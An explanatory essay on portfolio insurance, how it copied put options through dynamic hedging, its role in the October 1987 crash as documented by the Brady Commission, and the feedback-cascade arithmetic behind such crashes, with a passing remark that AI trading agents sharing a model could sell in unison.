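# Portfolio insurance, the 1987 crash and AI agents that act alike

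## What was portfolio insurance, and how was it carried out?

Portfolio insurance is a rule for trading shares, or contracts whose value follows shares, to keep a portfolio above a chosen minimum value, called the floor. An investor who follows the rule sells as prices fall and buys as they rise. American pension funds and other large institutions adopted it in the 1980s. It became notorious in October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 31 per cent over four trading days. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission, investigated the fall for President Reagan and found that portfolio insurers were among the heaviest sellers. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall those sales caused. The episode is also relevant to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that take actions,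 such as placing orders, with little or no human approval of each one. Agents that share a model or a rule may likewise all sell at once.

"Portfolio insurers" were the advisory firms and funds that traded by the rule. Despite the name, no insurance company backed the product and nobody promised to cover losses, so the protection depended entirely on how well these firms and funds traded.

### Copying a put option

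The rule imitates a put option, a contract that gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, called the exercise price, on a given date (or, with some puts, at any time up to that date). In *Counterperformativity*, an essay on financial models that undermine their own assumptions, MacKenzie and Bamford use the example of a share trading at $35. An investor who owns the share and buys a put with an exercise price of $30 can lose at most $5 on the share, plus the cost of the put, and keeps the gain if the price rises.

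A pension fund could in principle have bought puts on a whole share index, but the puts on offer in 1987 suited it badly, as Abken explained shortly after the crash in *An Introduction to Portfolio Insurance*. Exchange-traded index puts ran for nine months at most, while insurance programmes typically ran for one to five years. The puts also came with only a few exercise prices, and the buyer had to pay for the right to exercise early, which a fund with a fixed horizon did not need.

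The alternative was dynamic hedging, which means trading repeatedly to copy the payoff of an option. In the simplest case, there is one period and no interest, and a share that costs $100 today will be worth either $110 or $90 at the end. An investor with one share and one put with a strike price of $100 will finish with $110 or $100. An investor with half a share and $55 in cash gets the same result without buying a put. If the price rises, the half share is worth $55 and the total is $110. If it falls, the half share is worth $45 and the total is $100.

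Real prices move many times and by varying amounts, so the right fraction of a share keeps changing. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the standard formula for pricing options in 1973, and the fraction comes out of it. Let S be the share price, K the floor (the exercise price of the imaginary put), T the time left in years and σ the volatility, which is the standard deviation of a year's price changes. With no interest and no dividends,

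share + put = S × N(d1) + K × [1 − N(d2)],

where d1 = [ln(S/K) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T), d2 = d1 − σ√T, and N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The first term is the amount to hold in shares and the second the amount to hold in cash. N(d1), which traders call delta, is the fraction of a share to hold.

With a share price of $100, a floor of $100, one year to run and volatility of 20 per cent, d1 is 0.02/0.2, or 0.1, and N(d1) is about 0.54. The investor holds $54 of shares and $54 of cash. The total is $108 because a share ($100) and a put (about $8) would together cost that much. If the price falls to $90 soon afterwards, d1 drops to −0.43 and N(d1) to about 0.33. The table shows the same calculation for other prices, with the full year still to run.

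| Share price | Fraction of a share held | Value of shares held | Cash held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.72 | 79.0 | 35.3 | 114.3 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 108.0 |
| 90 | 0.33 | 30.1 | 73.5 | 103.6 |
| 80 | 0.15 | 12.4 | 88.8 | 101.2 |

So after a 10 per cent fall, the investor has to sell about a fifth of a share for every share insured, or nearly two fifths of the shares the investor still held before the fall. This textbook result is consistent with the Brady Commission's report that the typical model called for sales of more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after a 10 per cent fall. The sales are larger when the volatility used in the calculation is lower. At 15 per cent volatility instead of 20, the same fall requires the sale of about 26 per cent of a share for every share insured.

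Abken simulated the method on real prices from September 1986, with a fund that traded once a day and aimed to get back its starting value by 1 December. On 11 September the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, fell by 4.8 per cent. The fraction dropped from 0.20 to 0.12, and the fund sold more than 40 per cent of the shares it still held. By that evening it had lost 1.0 per cent since 3 September, against 5.9 per cent for the index. The index then recovered, and on 1 December an uninsured portfolio was up 0.4 per cent while the insured one was down 0.6 per cent. That gap of one percentage point was the price of the protection. *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, Constan's memoir of his time as a junior analyst on the Brady staff, describes the method as "a sell low and buy high strategy". An investor accepts those small losses in exchange for the floor, and does better than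 someone who bought the put if prices are less volatile than the put's price implied.

### What had to be true for it to work

Rubinstein (1988), one of the inventors of portfolio insurance, writes in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* that every such programme requires low transaction costs and continuous prices.

The first matters because the formula assumes that the investor adjusts the holding at every instant, which would be ruinous if each trade cost anything. Carlson (2007) explains in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that practitioners instead ran their models at intervals, often once a day, and traded in batches. Trading less often saved money but made the copy less accurate.

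Price continuity means that the price passes through every level on its way down, so the investor can sell a little at each. In the example above, an investor who trades all the way from 100 to 90 ends with $103.6. If the price jumps to 90 with no chance to trade in between, the same investor still has 0.54 of a share and $54, worth a total of $102.6. That one-dollar shortfall is tolerable, but a jump to anything below about 85 takes the portfolio below its floor of $100, and only a later rise in prices can bring it back up.

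The insurer also had to estimate the coming year's volatility, which nobody can observe in advance. *The Effects of Volatility Misestimation on Option-Replication Portfolio Insurance* (Rendleman and O'Brien, 1990) points out that the result depended critically on getting this estimate right. The owner of a real put avoids these problems because the price is settled on the day of purchase and the seller bears the risk of jumps and bad estimates.

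Portfolio insurance relied on people's decisions as well as a model. Abken stresses that providers used their own judgment to estimate volatility and decide when to trade, and some switched between ways of creating the insurance. Clients could also overrule the model, and at least one did on the day of the crash.

### The firms and their clients

In 1976, Hayne Leland, a finance professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea of copying puts for investors. He and his colleague Rubinstein brought in John O'Brien, who was developing products for a brokerage, to sell it. The three opened Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates in Los Angeles in 1981. The firm started with a test portfolio of $500,000, then took on $10 million each from the pension funds of Honeywell and Gates, according to the company history in the Los Angeles Times' *Leland O’Brien’s Image Marred in ‘Meltdown’*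 (1987). The turning point came in March 1984, when Manville, a manufacturer, put its entire $350 million pension fund into the programme. Other corporate funds followed, and competitors including J.P. Morgan and Chase Manhattan entered the business.

By autumn 1987 the firm managed $6 billion itself, and companies that leased its system managed another $24 billion. Together they made up about half of the industry, which the newspaper estimated at $61 billion the summer before the crash. The Brady Commission estimated $60 billion to $90 billion, and Abken $60 billion to $100 billion. The estimates vary widely because no one kept a register. The commission also reported that the assets covered had increased more than fourfold during 1987.

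Portfolio insurance was attractive partly because it seemed to make it safe to own more shares. The commission found that pension managers who adopted it typically moved more money into the rising market, reasoning that they could get out quickly if it turned. Even so, few investors used it. *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors* (Shiller, 1988) draws on a survey in which only 5.5 per cent of institutional investors said they used portfolio insurance, while 10.2 per cent had some policy of selling after losses. Shiller regards the product as a more systematic version of the old habit of selling after losses, citing Leland, who wrote in 1980 that rules of thumb such as "cut your losses" approximate the optimal strategy for certain investors. The new firms added scale and a formula that many large funds applied at the same time.

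### From Chicago futures to New York shares

Most insurers sold index futures rather than shares. These are contracts whose value follows a share index, so an investor can use them to trade the whole market at once. The most popular was the S&P 500 contract, which began trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange in 1982. A seller of futures gains when the index falls, so a fund that keeps its shares and sells futures against part of them has the same exposure as one that has moved that part into cash. In the worked example, the fund would keep its whole share, sell futures on 0.46 of a share at the start, and sell futures on another fifth of a share after the 10 per cent fall.

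Futures were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. Abken assumed trading costs of 0.33 per cent for futures and 1 per cent for shares. Several of the large insurers also had no access to their clients' shares, because the clients had authorised them to trade only futures.

Futures sales in Chicago affected share prices in New York through index arbitrage, which means buying whichever is cheaper, index futures or the underlying shares, and selling the other. The futures price is normally slightly above the price of the shares, because the buyer of a future earns interest on cash not yet spent, and that interest is usually worth more than the dividends forgone. Peter Fortune, who reviewed the crash for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston in 1993, calculates that a gap of 1.85 index points is worth $925 before costs on one contract, which covered 500 units of the index.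 Heavy sales of futures can push their price below that of the shares. Arbitrageurs respond to this shortfall, called the futures discount, by buying futures and selling shares, which narrows the discount by supporting the futures price and lowering share prices. Portfolio insurers can therefore lower the prices of the 500 shares in the index even if they sell only futures.

On the New York Stock Exchange, those sales went to specialists. Each stock had one specialist, a dealer with the exclusive right to make the market in it. In return, the specialist had to keep trading orderly by buying for its own account when sellers outnumbered buyers and selling from its inventory when buyers outnumbered sellers. This worked as long as the imbalances were small relative to the specialist's capital.

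Arbitrageurs have to sell a whole basket of stocks within moments, or the price gap they are trying to profit from may close. The exchange's Designated Order Turnaround (DOT) system made that possible by carrying orders electronically from a member firm to the right specialist. Previously, brokers had walked across the floor with paper tickets. Constan recalls that an upgrade in 1984 raised the limit to 100,000 shares an order. If a specialist did not report a trade within three minutes, the exchange confirmed it anyway at a reference price, and a trade without an outside buyer or seller went onto the specialist's own account.

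These arrangements gave the traders on the other side no warning of how much the insurers planned to sell. Bought puts do give some warning, because if many funds want to be out of shares before a fall goes past 25 per cent, the puts that protect them will be expensive, and anyone can look up the price. In August 1987, two months before the crash, Grossman (1987) contrasted bought puts with copied ones in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*. A fund that copies a put also intends to sell, but it places most of its orders only after prices have moved, and until then only the fund and its adviser know its plans. No market price reflected the insurers' combined plans, so traders who might have set money aside to buy from them could not tell how much they would need.

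## What happened in October 1987, and what did the Brady Commission conclude?

US share prices fell for four trading days, from Wednesday 14 October to Monday 19 October 1987. On Tuesday 20 October the system for settling futures and options trades came close to failing. Most of the detailed evidence comes from the Brady Commission, which had 60 days to investigate and reported on 8 January 1988. Its 44 staff came from universities and Wall Street. They worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York with more than 200 computer tapes of individual trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Crunching’ the Numbers Key to Brady Mission*. The commission could not compel anyone to testify, so it promised to leave names out of its report. The Washington Post nevertheless named Wells Fargo's investment unit as a big seller, and the Boston Globe named Fidelity's mutual funds as another.

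### Wednesday to Friday

Shares were expensive by past standards. The Dow had climbed from 777 in August 1982 to a peak of 2,722 in August 1987, and it stood at just over 2,500 on the morning of Wednesday 14 October. At 8.30 a.m. New York time the government announced a trade deficit of $15.7 billion for August, about $1.5 billion more than the markets had expected. Currency traders sold dollars, and bond traders sold Treasury bonds because a weaker dollar could raise inflation and deter foreign buyers. The yield on the 30-year bond went above 10 per cent for the first time in almost two years, which made shares look like poor value compared with bonds.

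Early the same day, news broke that members of the House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, were filing a bill to remove tax advantages from corporate takeovers. Carlson explains that the bill would have ended the deduction of some interest payments and taxed "greenmail", the premium that a company pays to buy back its shares from a hostile bidder. Investors rushed to sell the shares of likely takeover targets, which had led the market's rise, and those shares then led its decline.

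The Dow lost 44 points in the first half hour, before portfolio insurers had traded much. Their effect is easier to see at midday, when the index fell another 45 points in an hour. The Brady Commission attributed that fall mainly to the insurers' sales of futures. In the same hour, index arbitrageurs bought futures and sold about $300 million of shares, and those share sales made up almost a quarter of all trading on the New York Stock Exchange.

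Some insurers ran their models only after the close, so they responded to Wednesday's fall on Thursday morning. Insurers as a group sold about $380 million of futures in the first half hour that morning. The market had nearly recovered by 3.30 p.m., but it dropped 53 points in the last half hour. There was little news to explain the drop, and it puzzled many investors.

On Friday several index options expired. Prices had fallen so far that few of the remaining options had exercise prices near the market level, so traders who normally hedged with options sold futures instead. Portfolio insurers sold more than twice as much as on Thursday, and the Dow fell 108 points, its largest one-day point loss until then.

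The commission's tables of trading by large investors give these totals for the insurers:

| Day | Change in the Dow (points) | Insurers' futures sales ($ million) | Percentage of identified futures sales, excluding floor traders | Insurers' share sales ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | −95 | 534 | 14 | no figure |
| Thursday 15 October | −57 | 968 | 19 | 257 |
| Friday 16 October | −108 | 2,123 | 26 | 566 |
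| Monday 19 October | −508 | 4,037 | 43 | 1,748 |
| Tuesday 20 October | +102 | 2,818 | 38 | 698 |

Floor traders, known as locals, trade futures for themselves and usually end the day with small positions. The percentages exclude them in order to show what share of everyone else's selling came from portfolio insurers.

### The weekend backlog

By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10 per cent, enough for a typical model to call for selling a fifth of the portfolio. The commission estimated that between $60 billion and $90 billion in assets was insured. Using the lower figure, it concluded that insurers should already have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. The $12 billion depends on a typical rule and an uncertain total, and the upper estimate would have made it $18 billion.

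Clients who had already sold as much as their models required also had more to sell. One had followed its adviser's instructions exactly since Wednesday, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday. The commission called this an extreme case.

A few mutual fund groups had a similar problem. Their customers could cash in their holdings at Friday's closing price, and that day alone they withdrew $750 million more than the funds had raised by selling shares.

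As Grossman had warned, nobody could see exactly how much the insurers planned to sell, but anyone who understood the strategy could work out that a fall in prices would bring more sales. Carlson cites a Wall Street Journal article of 12 October, two days before the decline began, which reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". According to the commission's staff, traders clearly believed by the weekend that the insurers had sold less than their models required.

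Investors also received bad news unrelated to portfolio insurance. On Sunday the New York Times quoted remarks by Treasury Secretary James Baker that suggested the United States might stop supporting the dollar if West Germany did not ease credit. Early on Monday, reports came that US forces had attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf.

### Monday 19 October

Tokyo fell 2.5 per cent overnight, and London had fallen 10 per cent by midday local time. When New York opened at 9.30 a.m., the DOT system already held almost $500 million of orders to sell shares at whatever price they would fetch. Index arbitrageurs had placed about half. The rest included sales by the few insurers whose clients allowed them to sell shares as well as futures. In Chicago, insurers sold just under $400 million of futures in the first half hour.

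Many specialists delayed trading in their stocks for up to an hour because sellers far outnumbered buyers. Carlson, citing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets, writes that stocks worth 30 per cent of the S&P 500 had still not opened at 10 a.m. This distorted the published index, which used Friday's closing price for every stock that had not yet traded. Futures, which had opened on time, therefore seemed 10 to 17 index points cheaper than shares, when they would normally have been about one point more expensive.

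Many arbitrageurs sold shares without buying futures at the same time, because they expected futures to become even cheaper. But the specialists opened their stocks at prices as low as the futures already implied. The discount on futures had not been real, and the arbitrageurs had sold their shares for less than they expected. From about 10.50 a.m. they hurried to buy the futures they still needed. The S&P 500 contract rose from 254 to 265.5 in 50 minutes, and share prices rose with it.

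During this rally, one institution switched from selling futures to selling shares directly, because the futures discount made that more attractive. Between about 10.30 a.m. and 2 p.m. it sold 13 baskets of shares through DOT, each worth just under $100 million, for a total of almost $1.1 billion.

Portfolio insurers' sales overwhelmed the rally at about 11.40 a.m. Between then and 2 p.m., they sold about $1.3 billion of futures, 41 per cent of the volume excluding floor traders, and about $900 million of shares. The Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950, almost 9 per cent, and the futures fell 14.5 per cent.

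A rumour contributed to the last part of that fall. At 1.09 p.m. a news wire quoted the SEC's chairman, David Ruder, as saying that he might at some point want to discuss a very temporary trading halt with the exchange. The SEC soon denied that it was discussing a closure, and Ruder later told Congress that the reports had misinterpreted him. Traders in Chicago nonetheless feared that a closure would trap them in their positions, and some sold to get out first.

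After 2 p.m. arbitrage between the Chicago futures market and the New York stock market began to fail. DOT was running so late that arbitrageurs could not tell what price they would get for their shares, and many stopped trading. At first this helped share prices, because the large seller of baskets had stopped too, and the Dow was back at 2,000 by 2.45 p.m. But the arbitrageurs had also been the main buyers of futures. Insurers sold another $660 million of futures in the last hour and a half of futures trading, and the discount widened to 20 index points. Investors who might have bought shares held back when they saw that futures were priced far below the shares. The Dow closed at 1,738, down 508 points or 22.6 per cent. The S&P 500 futures had fallen 29 per cent.

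Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures that day, and three of them accounted for $2.8 billion. According to the text of the Brady Commission's report, three insurers also sold just under $2 billion of shares, out of $21 billion traded on the New York exchange. The commission's table, which covers only a sample of trades, shows $1.75 billion of share sales for all insurers. One mutual fund group sold about $800 million of shares.

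### Tuesday 20 October

Prices rose sharply at Tuesday's opening as buyers now outnumbered sellers in many stocks, and the Dow gained almost 200 points in the first hour. Specialists had ended Monday holding more than $1 billion of shares and used the rise to sell some of them. In a sample of 50 large stocks, about a third of the specialists set opening prices so high that the shares soon fell back to around Monday's close.

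At 10 a.m. the futures began to fall again, and by 12.15 p.m. they had lost 27 per cent. Insurers sold $1.75 billion of futures that morning. The usual buyers were missing because the New York exchange had barred brokers from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own account. At the lowest point, the futures price implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the index was just above 1,700. The commission compared this discount to a billboard that warned investors of further falls.

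The main options exchange in Chicago suspended trading at 11.45 a.m. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended S&P 500 futures at 12.15 p.m., after a rumour that New York was about to close. With the futures shut, the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When the futures reopened just after 1 p.m., still at a discount, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This sequence fits the commission's view that the futures market was pulling share prices down. It does not show how, because the closure removed both the insurers' main outlet for sales and the discouraging futures price that traders could see.

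One small futures market stayed open during the suspension. Its contract followed 20 large stocks, and between 12.18 and 12.50 p.m. its price jumped 32 per cent on trades worth only $83 million. The Wall Street Journal later suggested that a few big firms might have pushed the price up to rescue the market. The commission's staff examined who had bought and found no sign that the buyers had acted together. They thought the jump might still be worrying because it showed how little money could now move a price.

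Companies halted the next slide in the early afternoon by announcing that they would buy back their own shares. The Dow ended the day 102 points higher, a record gain, and by the evening companies had promised to spend more than $6 billion on buybacks.

### The clearing crisis

While prices swung, the firms that traded futures and options struggled to pay one another. A clearinghouse stands between the two sides of each trade and guarantees payment to both. It protects itself by collecting money, called margin, from traders whose positions have lost value, and it pays those whose positions have gained.

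On Monday the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's clearinghouse called for $1.6 billion in margin during trading hours, and the options clearinghouse called for $1.0 billion. As usual, neither paid out gains until the next day. A firm that had lost money on options and made the same amount on futures therefore had to find cash for the loss before it received the gain. On Tuesday morning the two clearinghouses called for another $3.0 billion.

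Firms normally borrowed such sums from banks for a few hours. Four Chicago banks handled the futures payments, and they had to confirm by about 8 a.m. New York time that each firm could meet its call. Many calls were for more than the banks usually lent. The banks wanted assurances from the firms' New York bankers, but had trouble reaching them, and the electronic system for transferring funds had been open for only an hour. By 8.20 a.m. the banks had confirmed every firm but one, and they confirmed the last before futures trading opened.

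The Federal Reserve issued a statement that same morning, at 8.15 a.m. according to the commission's main report and 8.41 a.m. according to one of its staff studies. The Fed affirmed its "readiness to serve as a source of liquidity", meaning it would make sure banks had money to lend. It also pushed down the overnight interest rate between banks, from over 7.5 per cent on Monday to about 7 per cent. New York Fed officials telephoned the heads of the big banks to urge them to keep lending. Carlson cites a newspaper report that Citicorp, after one such call, lent securities firms $1.4 billion on Tuesday, compared with $200 million to $400 million on a normal day.

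Payments still ran late. The transfer system broke down twice between 11 a.m. and 1.30 p.m., for almost two hours in total. The futures clearinghouse usually paid by noon, but two large firms did not get the $1.5 billion it owed them until after 3 p.m. The firms had already credited their customers with the gains, and many customers had withdrawn the money. False rumours that the clearinghouse could not pay frightened some buyers away from futures on the morning when the price was falling fastest. First Options of Chicago, an options clearing firm, needed emergency funds from its parent bank, and the Fed acted to let the bank provide them.

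No clearinghouse defaulted. The commission blamed the complexity of separate payment systems and found no underlying solvency problem. It believed that far worse might have followed if the Fed had not acted. That judgement is counterfactual, but the record of banks hesitating to lend supports it. Carlson also credits the Fed, but points out that markets worked worst on Tuesday, after the Fed's statement.

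### The commission's explanation

The commission attributed the first losses to the trade figures and the tax bill, not to portfolio insurance. It said those losses then set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and a few mutual funds. An ordinary investor may decide that shares have become too cheap to sell, but a portfolio insurer's model does not allow for this, and a mutual fund has to pay customers who want their money back, whatever its shares will fetch.

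Other traders foresaw these sales and sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. According to the commission, these traders included some hedge funds, pension funds and investment banks. Their selling lowered prices further, which required the portfolio insurers to sell more.

The commission's figures only partly support this claim. On Monday the investors it classed as "trading-oriented" sold $1.8 billion of shares and bought $1.3 billion, but in futures they sold $2.6 billion and bought $4.5 billion. Over the whole day, they bought about $1.5 billion more than they sold across the two markets. Some may well have sold in the morning and bought back in the afternoon, as the theory predicts, but daily totals don't show the timing of trades.

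According to this account, the links between the markets did harm in two ways. While index arbitrage worked, it carried the insurers' sales from Chicago to New York. When it stopped, futures lost their main buyers and fell to a discount, which discouraged people from buying shares. Restrictions on what institutions could trade made the gap between futures and share prices harder to close. Insurers confined to futures kept selling them at very low prices, while many investors in shares were not allowed to buy them.

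The commission saw an underlying mistake about liquidity, the ease with which investors can sell without moving the price much. On a normal day, a large fund could sell futures quickly because few others were selling then. Portfolio insurers assumed from this that they could all sell quickly in a crisis. The commission called this an "illusion of liquidity" and compared the insurers to a theatre audience running for one exit.

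Professional traders could absorb little of the selling. Specialists began Monday with at most about $3 billion of buying power and bought a net $486 million of shares over the day, while floor traders in Chicago bought a net $221 million of futures. In a sample of 50 large stocks, 30 per cent of specialists were net sellers. Investors who look for bargains had more money, but they needed time to study prices before committing it. Over the four days of the decline, only 3 per cent of US shares changed hands, while the market lost about $1 trillion in value.

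The insurers never made most of the sales that their models required. The commission estimated the required sales at $20 billion to $30 billion, and used $25 billion when it needed a single figure. In its tables, the insurers' net sales total about $9 billion by Monday's close and $11 billion by Tuesday's, excluding Wednesday's share trades, for which there are no figures. More than half of the $25 billion therefore remained unsold when prices stopped falling.

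So the account depends on both actual and expected sales. A trader who believed that another $15 billion of selling was coming had good reason to sell at once, or at least to put off buying. The insurers' influence could then have been greater than their share of trading. It is also much harder to measure, because the tapes recorded trades but not people's reasons for not buying.

The commission did not estimate how far prices would have fallen without portfolio insurance. It matched sales to price movements, often by the half hour, and inferred a cause from the pattern. But portfolio insurers sell because prices fall, so they would have sold heavily in any crash, whatever started it. The commission also chose to focus on what had turned a decline into a crash, and did not try to work out how much shares were really worth. It noted that foreign markets fell too and considered this a predictable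 response to New York, but did not test the idea.

James Gammill and Terry Marsh, two members of the Brady Commission's staff, relied heavily on its report in *Trading Activity and Price Behavior* (1988). They present their account only as a description of what happened and a starting point for economists who want to explain it. Other official inquiries differed over how important portfolio insurers were in the crash.

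### The five recommendations

The commission did not propose a ban on portfolio insurance. It concluded that shares, futures and options were in economic terms one market, and that the authorities should regulate them as one. It made five recommendations:

- One agency should coordinate the few rules that affect all three markets. The SEC oversaw shares and options, and a separate commission oversaw futures. The commission thought the Federal Reserve well qualified for the role but stopped short of a definitive choice.
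- A single system should clear shares, futures and options, so that firms could set gains in one market against losses in another and lenders could see a borrower's whole position.
- Margin requirements should be consistent. On 19 October a professional classed as a hedger could control $130,000 of shares through futures with a deposit of $7,500, but needed about $35,000 to buy the shares themselves.
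- The markets should adopt coordinated circuit breakers, which are rules that halt or limit trading once prices have moved by a set amount, instead of relying on the improvised closures of that October.
- Exchanges should record the customer behind every trade and the time of the trade. The futures exchanges could already identify who was trading and when, but the stock exchanges' records showed only the brokers.

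## How can a hedging rule turn a fall in prices into a crash?

The Brady Commission described a loop in which portfolio insurers' sales lowered share prices, and the lower prices triggered more sales by the insurers. Writers on the crash call this the cascade theory. Such a loop can end in a crash, or it can die out after adding a little to the first fall. Simple arithmetic shows what determines the outcome.

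### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose that bad news lowers share prices by s per cent. For each one per cent that prices fall, insurers sell enough to lower them by a further g per cent. This number g is the feedback gain. The insurers' first round of sales lowers prices by g × s per cent, that fall sets off a second round worth g × g × s, and so on. If g is below one, the total fall is

s + gs + g²s + g³s + … = s / (1 − g).

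The terms after the first add up to g times the total, T, so T = s + gT. Solving for T gives the formula. The table shows the total for news that lowers prices by 5 per cent.

| Feedback gain | Fall from the news | First round of sales | Second round | Third round | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.05 | 3.6 | 50 |

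The insurers barely add to the first fall in prices when the gain is 0.1, but they multiply it by ten when the gain is 0.9, although it takes 21 rounds of sales to reach nine tenths of the total fall. Raising the gain from 0.1 to 0.2 adds less than one percentage point to the total, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 takes the total from 25 per cent to 50. A market in which hedging is growing steadily can therefore seem safe until shortly before it becomes dangerous.

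At a gain of one, each round is as large as the one before and the sum has no limit. Above one, the rounds get larger. (The formula gives a negative number there, which means nothing, because the series no longer has a sum.)

The model is a better guide to whether a small fall stays small than to where a large one stops. Real prices cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, and insurers eventually run out of shares to sell. In the earlier example with a floor of $100, the investor's holding fell from 0.54 of a share at a price of $100 to 0.15 at $80, so most of the selling was over by then. The model also keeps g constant and adds percentages that should strictly be compounded.

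### What the feedback gain depends on

The gain is the product of three numbers:

g = insured share of the market × steepness of the rule × price impact.

Steepness is the percentage of the insured portfolio that the rule sells after a one per cent fall in prices. Price impact is the percentage by which prices fall when someone sells one per cent of all shares. Leland, the co-inventor of portfolio insurance, writes in *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*, a 2011 Foresight review for the British government, that a one per cent fall could typically require a sale of 2 per cent of the insured portfolio. If portfolio insurance covers 5 per cent of the market, insurers then sell 0.1 per cent of all shares for each one per cent fall. With a price impact of 1, those sales lower prices by a further 0.1 per cent, which is a gain of 0.1. For a gain of 0.9, the price impact would have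 to be 9.

Some rules make investors sell much more abruptly than others as the price falls. In Grossman's extreme case, an investor has 100 shares at $10 and a floor of $900. The investor keeps every share until the price reaches $9, then sells them all. An investor who copies a put with the same floor starts with about 69 shares and sells half of them at $9.

Hedging raises volatility more when insurers have chosen similar floors and end dates. Copying a put takes very large trades when it has little time left and its exercise price is close to the market price. In *Market Volatility and Feedback Effects from Dynamic Hedging*, Frey and Stremme show that hedging raises volatility less when hedgers' floors and dates differ, because few of them have to make such large trades at the same time. In their model, hedging multiplies volatility by a factor equivalent to 1/(1 − g). If hedgers make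 up 10 per cent of the market and underlying volatility is 20 per cent, volatility peaks at about 37 per cent when floors and dates are tightly bunched, but at only 24 per cent when they are widely spread.

The cascade theory depends on price impact, which is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. Leland calculates that in the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of how investors trade off risk and return, a one per cent fall in price makes investors willing to hold about 17 per cent more shares. That implies a price impact of about 0.06, which would make the gain in the example above 0.006, and the insurers' effect would be too small to notice. For a gain of 0.9, the price impact would have to be about 150 times as large.

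Price impact depends on the people who might buy. Pritsker (1997), in *Liquidity risk and positive feedback*, makes this explicit with a model of three groups: hedgers, "noise traders" who trade for unrelated reasons, and value investors, who buy when they think shares are cheap. With a single asset, his result reduces to

change in price = shock / (K − h),

where K is the number of extra shares that value investors buy for each dollar the price falls, and h is the number of extra shares that hedgers sell. Dividing top and bottom by K gives the cascade formula again, with a gain of h/K. K is larger when value investors are more willing to take risks and when they are more certain what shares are worth. So the gain can go up without any change in the insurers' rule or in the amount they insure. It is enough for buyers to become poorer or less sure of themselves.

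An Econlib article on program trading raises the objection that other investors should want to buy shares when portfolio insurers' sales alone lower prices. Those sales are not based on bad news about companies, so the shares are then worth more than they cost. Economists have offered several reasons why these buyers might not appear.

### Too little money ready to buy

Grossman argues that buyers have to set money aside before they know how much they will need. His model has three dates. On the first, some investors adopt portfolio insurance, and "market timers", his name for traders who profit from temporary price movements, decide how much capital to keep free. Money that a pension fund puts into mortgages, for example, is very costly to get back at short notice. On the second date, news arrives and the investors with portfolio insurance trade. On the third, the price returns to the level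 justified by fundamentals, so anyone who bought at a depressed price makes a profit.

If market timers know how many investors use insurance, they can forecast the dip and what they would earn by buying into it. They then commit more capital when more investors are insured, which keeps the dip small. The timers could learn almost as much from the price of real puts, but if the insurers copy puts instead of buying them, the timers have to guess how many investors are insured.

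Grossman imagines that half the time nobody uses insurance and half the time most investors do. Market timers who cannot tell which prepare for the average. As an invented example, suppose insured investors will sell either nothing or $10 billion of shares. Timers who set aside $5 billion will leave it all idle if nothing is sold, and will be $5 billion short if the shares are sold. Capital that is often idle earns less, so the timers may set aside even less than $5 billion.

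The shortage also hurts the insurers, who cannot guarantee a floor above the price at which buyers will take everything they are selling between them. An insurer who does not know how many others follow the same rule cannot work out that price.

Grossman thought that market timers might learn from experience. Heavier hedging makes prices more volatile, so timers can use volatility to estimate how much hedging there is and bring in more capital. This works only if hedging grows slowly, which it did not in 1987. Grossman did not claim that insurance had already raised volatility, and he described his proposals as a response to a problem that "may not now exist, and may never exist".

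In his model the timers can spend everything they have set aside. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe how buying power can also shrink as prices fall. Dealers buy partly with borrowed money. When they lose money, they trade less and the market becomes less liquid. Lenders then demand more margin, so the dealers can buy even less. In Pritsker's terms, K falls along with the price, so a gain that starts at 0.5 may not stay there.

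### Sales mistaken for bad news

Even investors with enough money to buy may hold back if they take the fall in prices as a warning. Gennotte and Leland (1990) study this in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*. Some investors in their model have private information about what shares are worth, and the rest treat the price as a clue to that information. If the price falls, the rest suspect that better-informed people are selling, and they lower their own estimate of what shares are worth. They do this even if the sellers are really portfolio insurers, because they can't tell who is selling.

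This makes price impact much larger than in the standard theory, and it can also make the price jump. People normally want more shares as the price falls, but insurers want fewer. If other investors are too worried to make up the difference, the total number of shares wanted can fall too. The invented figures below show what happens then in a market with 100 million shares, where the insurers follow the rule from the earlier example.

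| Share price ($) | Insurers want (millions) | Other investors want (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| 98 | 4.6 | 95.7 | 100.3 |
| 90 | 3.1 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| 80 | 1.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| 70 | 0.4 | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 102.1 |

At $100, investors want exactly the 100 million shares that exist. Suppose mildly bad news makes the other investors want 0.3 million fewer shares at every price. The price falls to $98, where total demand is again 100 million. If they want 0.4 million fewer, total demand is below 100 million at every price from $100 down to $70, and there are enough buyers only at about $67. A difference of 0.1 million shares, a thousandth of the market, separates a 2 per cent fall from a 33 per cent fall. *Hedging and market crashes*, a set of teaching slides by Krause, shows the same mechanism as a demand curve that slopes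 backwards over part of its length.

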